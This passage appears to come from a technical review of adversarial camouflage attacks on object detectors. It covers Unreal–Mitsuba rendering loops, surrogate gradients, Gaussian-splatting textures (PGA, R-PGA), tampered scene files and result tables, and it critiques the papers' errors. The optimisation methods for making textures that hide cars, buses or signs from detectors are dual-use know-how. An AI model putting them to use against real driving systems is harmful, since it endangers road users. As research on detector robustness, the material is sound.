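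Rotations also need a change of sign. Suppose a car points along the X axis and turns 30 degrees towards Y in Unreal. Its direction becomes (0.87, 0.50, 0), which the swap converts to (0.87, 0, 0.50). But a rotation of +30 degrees about Mitsuba's vertical axis gives (0.87, 0, −0.50), so the correct angle in Mitsuba is −30 degrees. With the wrong sign, the car's directions in the two renderers would be 60 degrees apart, and Mitsuba would assign part of the gradient to panels that are out of view in Unreal.

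The script rotates the object at the origin before moving it into place, because rotating it afterwards would swing it round the origin. At a pitch of exactly 90 degrees up or down, two of the three rotation angles have the same effect, so the system loses one direction of rotation. This problem is called gimbal lock, and it occurs when a camera looks straight down at a car.

For their earlier system, Phute and colleagues give Unreal's unit of length as the metre and Mitsuba's as the centimetre. For the later system, ALLUDE, they state that one Unreal unit is about 1 centimetre. The later value is correct. Epic Games' Unreal Engine documentation lists the centimetre as the default unit, and a *Community Tutorial* on Epic's developer site gives the same value for the engine's internal unit. The point (100, 200, 50) in Unreal is therefore 1 metre along, 2 metres across and half a metre up.

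If the script scaled every length by the same wrong factor, the image would not change, because a car that is 100 times larger and 100 times farther away looks the same. The mistake would matter if the script scaled only the distances. The Audi e-tron in ALLUDE is 4.86 metres long. Seen from the side at 20 metres, it would span about 155 pixels of a 1,280-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree field of view. At 100 times the distance, it would span fewer than two. Anyone who looked at the white test rendering would notice, so the wrong unit is more likely an error in the paper than in the working code.

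### What "end to end" means

Phute and colleagues call UNDREAM's optimisation end-to-end. Strictly, this would mean calculating the gradient through every step that produces the detector's image, including the engine's lighting. Neither UNDREAM nor ALLUDE does this. Their published descriptions also differ on which image the detector receives.

Keep $d_j$ for the detector's sensitivity to pixel $j$, and write $a_{jk}$ for the change in that pixel when texel $k$ gets slightly brighter. A superscript shows whether a value comes from Unreal ($U$) or Mitsuba ($M$). The exact gradient for the engine's image, and the two gradients that the systems use, are

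$$g_k=\sum_j d_j^{U}a_{jk}^{U},\qquad g_k^{\text{UNDREAM}}=\sum_j d_j^{U}a_{jk}^{M},\qquad g_k^{\text{ALLUDE}}=\sum_j d_j^{M}a_{jk}^{M}$$

In UNDREAM's published algorithm, the detector receives Unreal's images, and only the last part of the gradient calculation uses Mitsuba. This gives a surrogate gradient like the one Xu and colleagues used in CARLA, but with a 3D renderer instead of a flat, stretched patch.

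According to ALLUDE's July 2026 supplement, for each update, Mitsuba renders ten frames from along the camera path with the current texture. The detector's loss comes from those frames, and the gradient passes back through the same rendering. This gives the exact gradient of the loss in Mitsuba, but the attack has to work in Unreal.

In the earlier example, the shaded texel had an exact gradient of +0.24, or +0.80 with the shading left out. If Mitsuba's scene lacks that shade, UNDREAM gets +0.80, which still has the right sign. The detector may respond differently to Mitsuba's brighter image, with a sensitivity of, say, −0.2. ALLUDE's gradient is then −0.20, and the optimiser moves the colour the wrong way.

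| Method | Image the detector receives during optimisation | Renderer that supplies the texture's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CARLA | simple stretching of a flat patch |
| PAV-Camou | CARLA, with patterned panels from PyTorch3D | PyTorch3D |
| UNDREAM | Unreal Engine | Mitsuba |
| ALLUDE | Mitsuba | Mitsuba |

How much ALLUDE's substitution matters depends on what the Mitsuba scene contains. The steps Phute and colleagues list for UNDREAM copy camera and object positions but not the engine's lamps, fog or rain. For ALLUDE, they write that they optimised and scored each texture in the same weather, but they create that weather with Unreal's effects and do not explain how it gets into the Mitsuba frames. If it does not, the optimisation ran without the rain or fog of the final test.

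### When a surrogate gradient works

Surrogate gradients were already common in research on defences against adversarial examples. Some defences pass each image through a filter that has no useful gradient, which stops an ordinary gradient attack even if the classifier is no more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked such defences by using the real filter in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. They named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With BPDA and two techniques for other kinds of unusable gradient, they completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on such gradients and partly broke the seventh.

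Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA works as long as the approximation is similar to the real function, although it often takes more steps. A simple calculation shows why. To a first approximation, one PGD step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss by

$$\Delta L\approx-\alpha\Big(\sum_{k\in\text{right}}|g_k|-\sum_{k\in\text{wrong}}|g_k|\Big)$$

where "right" and "wrong" refer to the texels for which the surrogate has the correct or incorrect sign. If texels with 80% of the total gradient have the right sign, the step lowers the loss by 60% as much as an exact one would. At 50% it achieves nothing, and below that it raises the loss.

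An exact gradient is better where one is available. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), PGD with the full gradient always beat PGD with BPDA, although the test covered only two images. BPDA also assumes that a filter's output resembles its input, and *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes countering it with filters that violate this assumption.

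Misalignment between the two renderers is probably the most serious error. Suppose the detector's sensitivity alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 from one pixel to the next. If Mitsuba draws the car one pixel too far to the right, each texel gets its neighbour's value, and every sign is wrong. If the sensitivity changes sign only every eight pixels, the same shift gives one texel in eight the wrong sign. A small error in the camera's position can therefore ruin the fine detail of a pattern but leave its broad areas of colour almost unaffected.

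Objects in front of the target cause another error. When a pedestrian walks in front of a bus in Unreal, the pixels that show the pedestrian still affect the loss. If the Mitsuba scene contains only the bus, the program passes the gradient from those pixels to the bus texels hidden behind the pedestrian, even though these texels have no effect on the Unreal image. UNDREAM can track other objects and reproduce them in Mitsuba, but the researcher has to select them.

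Errors in brightness are less harmful because they reverse the sign of a texel's gradient only when the program combines pixels or frames that are lit differently, as with the texel in sun and shade.

Athalye and colleagues also tested using the approximation in place of the real function on both the forward and backward passes, which is how ALLUDE's supplement describes its use of Mitsuba. This did not work at all against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another. Those defences used filters that interfere with gradients, while Mitsuba is a detailed renderer whose images may come close to Unreal's, so the attack could lose much less strength here. Scoring the same finished texture in both renderers would measure the loss, but Phute and colleagues do not report this comparison for ALLUDE.

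Another option is to estimate the gradient in the engine itself. *Transform a Nondifferentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable Rasterizer with Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, a paper on Intel's website, shows how to do this in existing rendering engines with a few small programs on the graphics card. The method makes random changes to the scene's parameters, renders the result and estimates the gradient from the differences. This would remove the mismatch between two renderers, but the random changes add noise to the gradient.

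### UNDREAM's results

Phute and colleagues tested UNDREAM with PGD and Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. Before the attack, classification accuracy and detection mAP were both 100.

| Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, Auto-PGD | mAP, PGD | mAP, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 45.3 | 40.2 |
| 100 | 31.6% | 28.3% | 45.0 | 32.8 |
| 200 | 23.8% | 20.0% | 29.5 | 19.8 |
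| 255 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 14.3 | 15.8 |

Phute and colleagues give in their text a detection mAP of 6.9% for the strongest attack, but in their table they report 14.3 for PGD and 15.8 for Auto-PGD. The table is the safer source because it lists each attack and budget separately. All three values indicate a large drop.

The experiments show that the loop can produce effective textures, but they are narrow in scope. Phute and colleagues used one detector, DETR, and list four objects (a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella) in a park and a city. They did not compare the textures with pasted patches, so the results cannot show how much the connection to Unreal contributed.

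The table also lacks a random-colour control, which matters especially for DETR. On Liu and colleagues' simulated Impala, random colours alone cut DETR's score from 89.3% to 44.1%, close to the 45.3 that UNDREAM's PGD reached at a budget of 50. On the military truck in TACO, random colours had almost no effect on the same detector. UNDREAM's lowest scores probably required optimisation, but part of the drop at smaller budgets may come from the detector's difficulty with any unusual surface.

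Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is following a poor gradient. One is that a larger budget brings no more success. UNDREAM does not show this sign, since accuracy falls or stays level with every increase. Another is that an attack fails in some cases even with no limit on its changes. At the full budget of 255, DETR still classified 9.5% of cases correctly. That would suggest a weak optimiser in an ordinary image attack, but here the attacker controls only the object's surface, and the object's shape and surroundings may be enough for a correct answer in some frames.

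A third sign is that a one-step attack does better than an iterative one. In ALLUDE's sampled tests, success rates did not differ significantly between FGSM, a one-step method, and three iterative methods. The sample was small, so the tests could have missed real differences. But the result would also make sense if the extra steps improved the texture in Mitsuba without making it more effective in Unreal.

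### What ALLUDE added as software

UNDREAM ran only on Windows. For ALLUDE, Phute and colleagues made the loop work on Linux servers without screens, which is how most research groups run large computations. Researchers can now test many combinations of objects, weather and camera paths on several machines at once.

The move caused a brightness problem. On Windows, the display system automatically converts the engine's linear light values to sRGB, the standard encoding for image files, but a Linux server without a screen saves the unconverted values. A linear value of 0.20, which should become about 0.48 in sRGB, stays at 0.20. Every mid-tone is therefore much too dark, and the detector receives images unlike those in its training data. Phute and colleagues supply a configuration that forces the conversion.

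Unreal, Mitsuba and PyTorch, the deep-learning library that runs the detector, also could not share one process on Linux. They depend on different versions of the same basic C++ library and manage processor threads and the graphics card in incompatible ways. ALLUDE therefore runs Unreal in a main process, which renders the scene and loads each new texture. At every iteration, this process starts a second one, which calculates the gradient with Mitsuba and PyTorch, updates the texture and then closes, releasing the graphics card's memory.

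The editor sometimes crashed while Unreal waited for the second process, because Unreal's garbage collector tried to read data that no longer existed. Phute and colleagues fixed this by adding a validity check to Unreal's Python plugin and protecting the data during the wait. The fix does not require rebuilding the engine.

The ALLUDE library makes CARLA's towns and objects usable in Unreal Engine 5.7 without CARLA. Their latest versions previously depended on CARLA's modified copy of Unreal Engine 5.5, and anyone who wanted to edit them had to install CARLA from its source code. The library contains eight towns and 14,142 files, about 18 gigabytes in total.

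Some of CARLA's scripted components did not work after the move, so Phute and colleagues removed them. The library supplies maps, objects, materials and weather effects but not CARLA's server. A researcher can use it to render a parked bus in the rain, but a closed-loop test would need another program to turn the detector's output into steering and braking.

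## Replacing the simulator with a reconstruction of a real scene

An attack that pairs a game engine with a differentiable renderer renders the same car twice, and it can lose strength wherever the two images differ. Another approach needs only one renderer. The attacker photographs the car from many sides, and a program rebuilds it as a 3D model that looks like the photographs and supplies gradients. This requires neither a ready-made mesh of the car nor a simulated copy of the street. A drawback is that photographs record paint and light together, while the attacker can change only the paint.

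### Neural radiance fields

The first models of this kind were neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in 2020. A NeRF is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a density and a colour. To compute a pixel, the program follows its line of sight into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and blends the colours so that dense points hide those behind them. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs.

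Every step of rendering a NeRF has a gradient, so an attacker can pass a detector's error back to the object. In their survey, Hull and colleagues describe two such attacks. Adv3D (2023) represented target vehicles as NeRFs. TT3D (2024) used a NeRF to obtain a mesh, changed its shape and texture together, and tested the result in other renderers, including Blender. Hull and colleagues note that TT3D scaled poorly because the optimisation took so much computation. An attack may need many thousands of renderings, and each NeRF rendering requires many network queries per pixel.

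### 3D Gaussian splatting

Kerbl and colleagues published a faster alternative, 3D Gaussian splatting, in 2023. It replaces the network with a long list of soft coloured blobs, called Gaussians or splats. A blob centred at $\mu$ has the following strength at a point $x$:

$$g(x)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the blob's size, shape and direction, and the program builds it from three lengths and a rotation. For example, a blob lying flat against a car door might have lengths of 10 centimetres in both directions along the door and 1 centimetre perpendicular to it. Its strength is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 10 centimetres from the centre along the door, and 0.14 at 2 centimetres straight out from the centre.

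To draw an image, the program flattens each blob into an ellipse on the picture and sorts the blobs from near to far. The colour of pixel $j$ is then

$$p_j=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_{ij}\prod_{m<i}(1-\alpha_{mj})$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its opacity multiplied by the strength of its ellipse at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past all the nearer blobs. Suppose three blobs cover a pixel, with $\alpha$ values of 0.6, 0.5 and 1 from front to back. Their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If their colours are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the pixel is 0.66.

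These weights are also the gradients for colour. Brightening the front blob by 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.06, so the attacker multiplies the detector's sensitivity to the pixel by 0.6 to get the gradient for that blob's colour. The blobs fade out gradually, so their positions and sizes also have useful gradients, without the special treatment a mesh needs at its edges.

To reconstruct a scene, the program estimates a rough cloud of 3D points from the photographs, places a blob at each one, and adjusts the blobs until the renderings match the photographs.

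### How one blob can show several colours

Highlights and reflections make a real car's colour vary with the viewing direction, so each blob's colour does too. The usual method stores the colour as coefficients of spherical harmonics, which are smooth patterns over all directions. Order zero is a constant, order one adds a gradual change from one side to the other, and higher orders add finer variation. With orders up to two, a blob has nine coefficients for each colour channel, or 27 in total.

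An attack can exploit this freedom. Let $u$ be the component of the viewing direction along the car, and keep only two terms of the colour, $k_0+k_1u$. A camera at 45 degrees towards the front of the door has $u=0.71$, and one at 45 degrees towards the rear has $u=-0.71$. With $k_0=0.5$ and $k_1=0.57$, the same blob has brightness 0.9 from the front and 0.1 from the rear. If a bright spot helps the attack in the first view and a dark one helps in the second, the optimiser can provide both. Someone painting the car has to choose one colour, so the attack loses part of its effect.

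Misplaced blobs cause a similar problem. A blob just below the surface may be hidden when viewed head-on but visible between its neighbours at a steep angle. The optimiser can then give it a colour that suits only the steep view.

### PGA step by step

In *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems using a method called PGA, which they present as the first physical attack built on Gaussian splatting.

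1. They reconstruct the object and its surroundings from photographs. According to the paper's supplement, this takes 200 to 300 views, which can come from a single video. Extra terms in the loss keep the blobs on the object's surface.
2. They choose camera positions around the object and render the scene. A segmentation model outlines the area to be painted, and the program combines the rendered pattern with an unaltered copy of everything else.
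3. They add faint noise to the background and adjust it to help the detector find the car. This stops as soon as the detector succeeds or after ten rounds.
4. They change the pattern to lower the detector's confidence in the box that best overlaps the true one. Only the constant colour term $k_0$ may change, so any change looks the same from every direction. When the attack succeeds in one view, they move on to the next, which prevents easy views from dominating the pattern.
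5. After many passes over the views, they convert the blobs into a mesh with an ordinary texture.

Steps 3 and 4 work against each other. With $M$ equal to 1 on the painted area and $\sigma$ for the noise, the problem is

$$\min_{k_0}\ \max_{|\sigma|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(I(k_0)+\sigma\,(1-M)\big)$$

The inner maximisation makes the background less favourable to the attack, so a pattern that depends on one particular background should not survive. But the noise is very weak, with a budget of 0.001, or about a quarter of one colour step in an ordinary image file if colours run from 0 to 1. In the supplement, the score of Faster R-CNN, the detector under attack, stayed between 0.025 and 0.044 when the budget was changed by a factor of ten in either direction.

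PGA also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and colours far from the background's main colours. The weight of these penalties matters much more. When it was raised from 0.1 to 1, Faster R-CNN still scored 0.88, so the attack had almost no effect.

### PGA's advantage over earlier textures

Lou and colleagues tested PGA on 1,440 CARLA images taken in sunny and cloudy weather from 5 to 20 metres away. To compare it with methods that depend on a simulator, they reconstructed the car from CARLA images instead of real photographs. The patterns covered only part of the bodywork. Averaged over four detectors and all distances, mAP@50 was 0.856 for plain paint, 0.443 for RAUCA and 0.229 for PGA.

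RAUCA was designed to cover the whole car, so partial coverage puts it at a disadvantage. In the supplement's full-coverage test, RAUCA averaged 0.110 and PGA 0.059, so PGA still won, but by about 5 points instead of 21.

The two new techniques explain only part of the gap. Two versions of PGA without one or both of them averaged 0.273 and 0.305, still far below RAUCA's 0.443. Lou and colleagues do not say whether the test images show a different part of the town from the reconstruction. If they show the same part, PGA had the advantage of optimising its pattern in the test scene.

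The supplement also shows that the attack transfers unevenly between detectors. A pattern on a pedestrian in CARLA cut Faster R-CNN's score from 1.00 to 0.13, but YOLOv5 still scored 0.81. On a 1:24 model car photographed from 50 centimetres, the average score over four detectors was 0.879 for plain paint, 0.367 for RAUCA and 0.287 for PGA. Lou and colleagues also tried PGA on a full-size car.

### Separating paint from light

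Restricting the attack to $k_0$ stops it from giving a blob a new colour for each view, but $k_0$ still combines the paint's colour with the lighting in the photographs. Suppose a door painted mid-grey, with a value of 0.5, stands in shade that passes 30% of the light. Its value is then 0.15 in both the photographs and the blob. PGA may raise that value to 0.9, although even pure white paint would reach only 0.3 in that shade. If the attacker then paints the door with a colour of 0.9, it appears as 0.27 in the same shade.

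*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores the paint's colour separately from the lighting. Each blob records its albedo (the colour of the paint itself), roughness, metallic value and the direction its surface faces. The renderer computes the visible colour from the rendering equation. Direct light comes from an environment map, a panoramic image of the light arriving from all sides. Spherical harmonics now describe only the light that other surfaces reflect onto the blob.

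The attack changes only the albedo, which is one colour per blob. The front and rear cameras in the earlier example therefore record the same paint, and its appearance in their images differs only because of lighting and gloss. The attacker can also replace the environment map to see how the pattern looks at dusk or under cloud, which PGA cannot do.

The program still has to separate each photographed colour into paint and light, and many combinations of the two give the same pixel. Photographs from many sides reduce the number of possible combinations. When Lou and colleagues tried to separate paint from light across the whole scene, the reconstruction collapsed because too few cameras captured the edges of the street, so they reconstructed only the car.

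### Relighting the background

A car lit for dusk would look wrong on a sunny street, so R-PGA also changes the background. It uses an image-translation model, a neural network that converts an image into a different version of itself. The network receives the original background, the difference between the car's old and new appearance, and the new environment map.

The network works on compressed versions of the images. It learns how to shift the numbers that encode a sunny street so that they encode the same street under cloud, and it makes the change in a single step. Its training data were 21,600 pairs of CARLA images showing 18 vehicle models in five kinds of light and weather.

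The image that the detector receives is

$$I=M_p\,R(a)+M_u\,I_0+(1-M_p-M_u)\,B$$

where $M_p$ marks the painted panels, $M_u$ marks the rest of the car and $B$ is the relit background. $R(a)$ is the rendering of the blobs with albedo $a$, and $I_0$ is the original photograph. If the code follows this formula, the wheels and windows keep their original light while the painted doors and the street change. The optimisation would also be limited to camera positions from which someone took a photograph.

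Lou and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on CARLA, which differs from the real world, but they trained their own background network only on CARLA data. A car reconstructed from real photographs would therefore appear in a street whose lighting changes imitate the simulator's.

### Sampling the hard conditions more often

EoT minimises the average loss, so a texture can do well on average and still fail from one angle. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier textures failed from similar directions, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. R-PGA renders these difficult conditions more often.

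They divide all combinations of camera pitch, direction, distance and lighting into a fixed set of conditions and keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. Whenever the program renders condition $i$ and measures a loss $L_i$, it updates the score and then the probability of choosing each condition next:

$$s_i\leftarrow\mu\,s_i+(1-\mu)\,L_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

In the experiments, $\mu$ is 0.5, so each update keeps half the old score. The temperature $\tau$ is 1, and a lower value concentrates sampling on the hardest conditions.

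Suppose three conditions have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the scores equal these losses. The exponentials are 1.105, 1.105 and 2.460, which add up to 4.670. The program samples each easy condition with a probability of about 0.24 and the hard one with about 0.53, whereas uniform sampling would give each a third.

Lou and colleagues connect this sampling to the log-sum-exp function, a smooth substitute for the largest loss:

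$$J=\tau\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau},\qquad \max_i L_i\ \le\ J\ \le\ \max_i L_i+\tau\log n$$

$n$ is the number of conditions. Lowering $J$ lowers an upper bound on the worst loss. The gradient of $J$ is the average of the individual gradients, weighted by $e^{L_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}$. If conditions are sampled with these weights as probabilities, the gradient for each sampled condition is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$, so there is no need to search for the worst condition.

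| Three conditions with losses 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 | Probability of the hard condition | Value of $J$ | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.53 | 1.54 | 0.9 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

At a temperature of 1, the upper limit is loose. The loss for one image is a confidence between 0 and 1, so the hardest condition is at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely to be sampled as the easiest. With 999 conditions at 0.1 and one at 0.9, the program would sample the hard one 0.22% of the time, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling. The method is then much closer to optimising for the average case than for the worst case. The preference for hard conditions would be stronger if the table stores the loss summed over a batch of images, but the paper is unclear about this.

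### Where the claimed equivalence fails

Lou and colleagues claim to prove that their sampling is equivalent to gradient descent on $J$. The algebra is correct, but the proof uses the current losses, while the method samples using smoothed past losses.

In the example with three conditions, if an update to the texture lowers the hard condition's loss from 0.9 to 0.1, all three losses are equal and the gradient of $J$ gives each a weight of one third. The table still holds 0.9 for the hard condition until the program renders it again. After that, its score is 0.5, and the program chooses it with a probability of 0.43. The sampled gradient therefore differs, on average, from the gradient of $J$.

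The difference is greatest at the start because every score begins at 10. One visit to a condition with a loss of 0.1 lowers its score to 5.05, which makes it about 140 times less likely to be chosen than a condition the program has not visited. Lou and colleagues chose this starting value so that the program tries every condition early on. After about ten visits to a condition, the starting value adds less than 0.01 to its score.

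Matching gradient descent on $J$ exactly would require computing the current loss of every condition at every step, so the method keeps a table of scores instead. Once the texture changes slowly and the program has visited every condition several times, the scores should be close to the losses and the method should approximate gradient descent on $J$. At a temperature of 1, no condition becomes very rare, which helps keep the table up to date.

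The sampling seems to help in practice. The average score over six detectors in CARLA was 0.097 without it and 0.068 with the complete method. Lou and colleagues also claim that the sampling removes the worst failures, and they support this mainly with plots in which R-PGA's loss is lower and flatter across viewing angles.

### R-PGA in CARLA

The main test used 4,320 CARLA images for each texture, covering six kinds of light and weather, four distances, and camera angles from ground level to directly overhead. As with PGA, Lou and colleagues reconstructed the car from CARLA images. They optimised against YOLOv3 and also tested on YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, Deformable DETR and the Pyramid Vision Transformer.

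The printed averages are 0.61 for the unpainted car, 0.23 for RAUCA, 0.13 for RAUCA-E2E and 0.07 for R-PGA. Several do not match the six results they summarise, so the table gives both the printed and recalculated averages. It also gives the results for YOLOv3 in CARLA and on a model car.

| Surface | YOLOv3, CARLA | Six detectors, printed average | Six detectors, recalculated | YOLOv3, model car |
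|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 0.525 | 0.613 | 0.630 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.324 | 0.358 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.238 | 0.255 | 0.328 |
| RAUCA | 0.187 | 0.226 | 0.248 | not tested |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.133 | 0.140 | 0.345 |
| PGA | 0.032 | 0.157 | 0.157 | not tested |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.284 |

The errors make the rival methods look slightly stronger than they were, so correcting them increases R-PGA's lead. YOLOv3 scored only 0.525 on the original paint, probably because the test includes steep and overhead views. Lou and colleagues had left these views out of the PGA test because detectors handle them badly.

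R-PGA barely improved on PGA against YOLOv3, and most of its gain came from transfer to other models. YOLOX's score, for example, fell from 0.302 with PGA to 0.033 with R-PGA. The Pyramid Vision Transformer was the most resistant of the six models, with a score of 0.252.

Lou and colleagues also removed each component in turn. The average rose from 0.068 to 0.126 without the separation of paint and light, and to 0.107 without the relit backgrounds. Separating paint from light contributed the most. They give no spread over repeated runs, so it is uncertain whether the relit backgrounds or the hard-condition sampling contributed more.

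These results support relighting as a way to make a texture work in varied weather. They provide little evidence about the advantage of real photographs over a simulator, because both the reconstruction and the test used CARLA.

### Larger detectors

Lou and colleagues then tested the textures on two detectors that they call vision foundation models: DINO, a later relative of DETR, and GLIP, which learned to match regions of an image with words. R-PGA, which had nearly eliminated detection by YOLOv3, lowered DINO's score only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67, so both models still found the car most of the time.

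The table with these results mislabels some methods. Its YOLOv3 row swaps the scores of ACTIVE and DTA and mixes up those of RAUCA-E2E and two other methods. The numbers follow the order of methods in the main table instead of the headings above them. Plain paint, RAUCA, PGA and R-PGA have the same positions in both orders, so their scores are labelled correctly. The lowest rival scores were 0.77 on DINO and 0.69 on GLIP, so R-PGA leads under either order, though by less than 0.03.

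These models were already several years old by 2026, though Lou and colleagues describe them as "the most advanced large-scale vision systems". The FCA texture nearly eliminated DINO's detections in the PAV-Camou test on a toy car, so DINO is not always this resistant. Its scores in the two tests may differ because of the model version, the car or the viewing angles.

### R-PGA on a model car

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 model Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs per texture from 20 to 50 centimetres away. YOLOv3 scored 0.913 on the original paint and 0.284 with R-PGA. They report that R-PGA beat the best rival, which they name as RAUCA-E2E, by 0.061. However, their table shows that ACTIVE did better than RAUCA-E2E, with 0.328, so the lead is 0.044. They did not include PGA, so the test cannot show whether the additions in R-PGA help on a physical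 object.

R-PGA lost more of its effect outside CARLA than ACTIVE did. R-PGA cut YOLOv3's score by 96% relative to the original paint in CARLA, but by 69% on the model car. ACTIVE cut it by 63% in CARLA and 64% on the model car. The camera angles differed between the tests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that R-PGA's more realistic rendering closed the gap between simulation and printed stickers.

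Lighting also remained a problem. R-PGA had the lowest score in strong, normal and low light, but its score rose from 0.185 in normal light to 0.364 in low light. The score for ACTIVE, which has no relighting, rose slightly less, from 0.243 to 0.396. DTA and two other textures did much worse, scoring above 0.8 in low light.

### A tampered scene file

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the angle-dependent colour that PGA and R-PGA try to prevent as an attack. The attacker downloads a public splatting scene, renders it from chosen angles and alters those renders with an image generator. The attacker then refits the blobs so that the chosen angles show the altered object while all other angles show the original. A car can look normal from the street and like a patch of grass from above. The attacker does not need the original photographs or access to the detector that will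 later process the scene.

Hull and colleagues measured success only in views where the detector had found the object before the attack, and combined the results of six detectors.

| Object and disguise | Views with the object detected before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 509 | 65.4% |
| Car as road | 509 | 50.7% |
| Stop sign as clock | 707 | 58.6% |
| Stop sign as football | 707 | 40.3% |

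Unlike an adversarial texture, the tampered file affects only someone who loads the scene to train or test a vision model. A camera pointed at the real car would record its ordinary paint. The pattern cannot be reproduced faithfully on the car, because a single blob may be green from the side and grey from above. Hull and colleagues explicitly exclude printed and re-photographed objects from their threat model. Their success rates are therefore evidence about the security of shared scene files and cannot be compared with those for painted vehicles.

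Anyone testing a driving system in a downloaded scene would want to compare the scene with the original photographs, but these are often unavailable. Hull and colleagues rebuilt two published defences whose code was not public, and these restored on average only 6.1% and 2.5% of the detections lost to the attack. Limiting each blob to one constant colour did not restore detection from above either. YOLOv8's score for the car disguised as grass was 0.02 with the full colour model and 0.03 with constant colours. However, the limit makes the attacker's change harder to hide from someone who inspects the scene from other sides, because a blob's colour can no longer vary with the viewing angle.

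## How object type, camera path and weather change the result

Most of the scores so far come from cars viewed from fixed positions. In *ALLUDE* (July 2026), Phute and colleagues varied much more in two experiments. In a configuration study, they optimised a new texture for each of 100 combinations of object, camera path, weather, attack algorithm and detector. In a retest, they put finished textures, among them CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, on one car and viewed each in the same 13 conditions.

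### A sample of 100 configurations

ALLUDE offers ten objects, five camera paths, nine kinds of weather, four attack algorithms and three detectors, which makes 5,400 combinations. Each combination needs its own optimisation, so Phute and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 100 of them. This method covers the options for each factor evenly, so each camera path appears 20 times and each object ten times, and it combines the options from different factors at random.

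Purely random draws would also include about ten buses, but could easily include six or 14. Latin hypercube sampling guarantees ten, but it does not balance the combinations of object and path. Ten objects and five paths form 50 pairs, so each pair gets two runs on average and some may get none.

Every run started from random noise, and each iteration used 40 frames from the camera path. FGSM ran for one iteration, PGD and Auto-PGD for 10 each, and AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, for 20. Phute and colleagues counted a run as a success if mAP@50 with the texture was below 0.5.

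In 14 configurations, the detector scored zero on the object in its ordinary paint. No texture could lower that score, so the success rate excludes these runs. The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 runs (46.5%) and lowered the score by at least 0.10 in 62.

The exclusion removes only scores of exactly zero, so if an ordinary bus scored 0.4 in heavy fog, a texture that did nothing would still count as a success. Phute and colleagues do not report the plain-paint scores for the 86 runs, so readers cannot tell how often this happened. The count of 62 avoids the problem because it is based on the fall in score from plain paint. Phute and colleagues also did not test a random-noise texture in these configurations, so the optimisation may have contributed little to some of the 40 successes.

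### Differences between objects

| Object | Scored runs | Score below 0.5 | Score down by at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bus | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Bench | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Car | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Parking meter | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Stop sign | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Fire hydrant | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Attacks succeeded most often on traffic lights and buses (16 of 18 runs) and least often on pedestrians and fire hydrants (1 of 20). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with so few runs.

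Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mainly by their outline, which paint cannot change, while buses, traffic lights and stop signs have prominent surfaces for an attacker to paint. The stop sign doesn't fit this explanation well, because the attack on it succeeded only three times in ten. Its pattern covered only the face, and a camera circling the sign spends about half its path behind it. The pedestrian's pattern covered only the clothing, so the smaller painted area may explain part of the pedestrian's apparent robustness.

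Each object also had just one 3D model and one setting. The bus always stood in CARLA's Town 10 and the hydrant always in Town 2. Unreal applies textures differently from object to object, so the same budget produces a different visible change on each, as Phute and colleagues acknowledge. The table shows large differences between these ten models in these ten places, but showing that hydrants in general resist such attacks would require testing several hydrants in several towns.

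### Camera paths and the excluded runs

In one static view, the camera looks at the object from the front at the object's height, and in the other it looks down from a raised position. The tight orbit circles the object at about 5 to 10 metres and the wide orbit at about 20 to 30 metres. The flyover passes the object in a straight line, at about 6 to 30 metres and with changing pitch.

Phute and colleagues give only percentages for the paths. With 20 runs per path, however, one set of whole numbers matches both those percentages and the total of 40 out of 86:

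| Camera path | Excluded runs | Scored runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, elevated | 11 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Static, frontal | 3 | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Tight orbit | 0 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Wide orbit | 0 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Flyover | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

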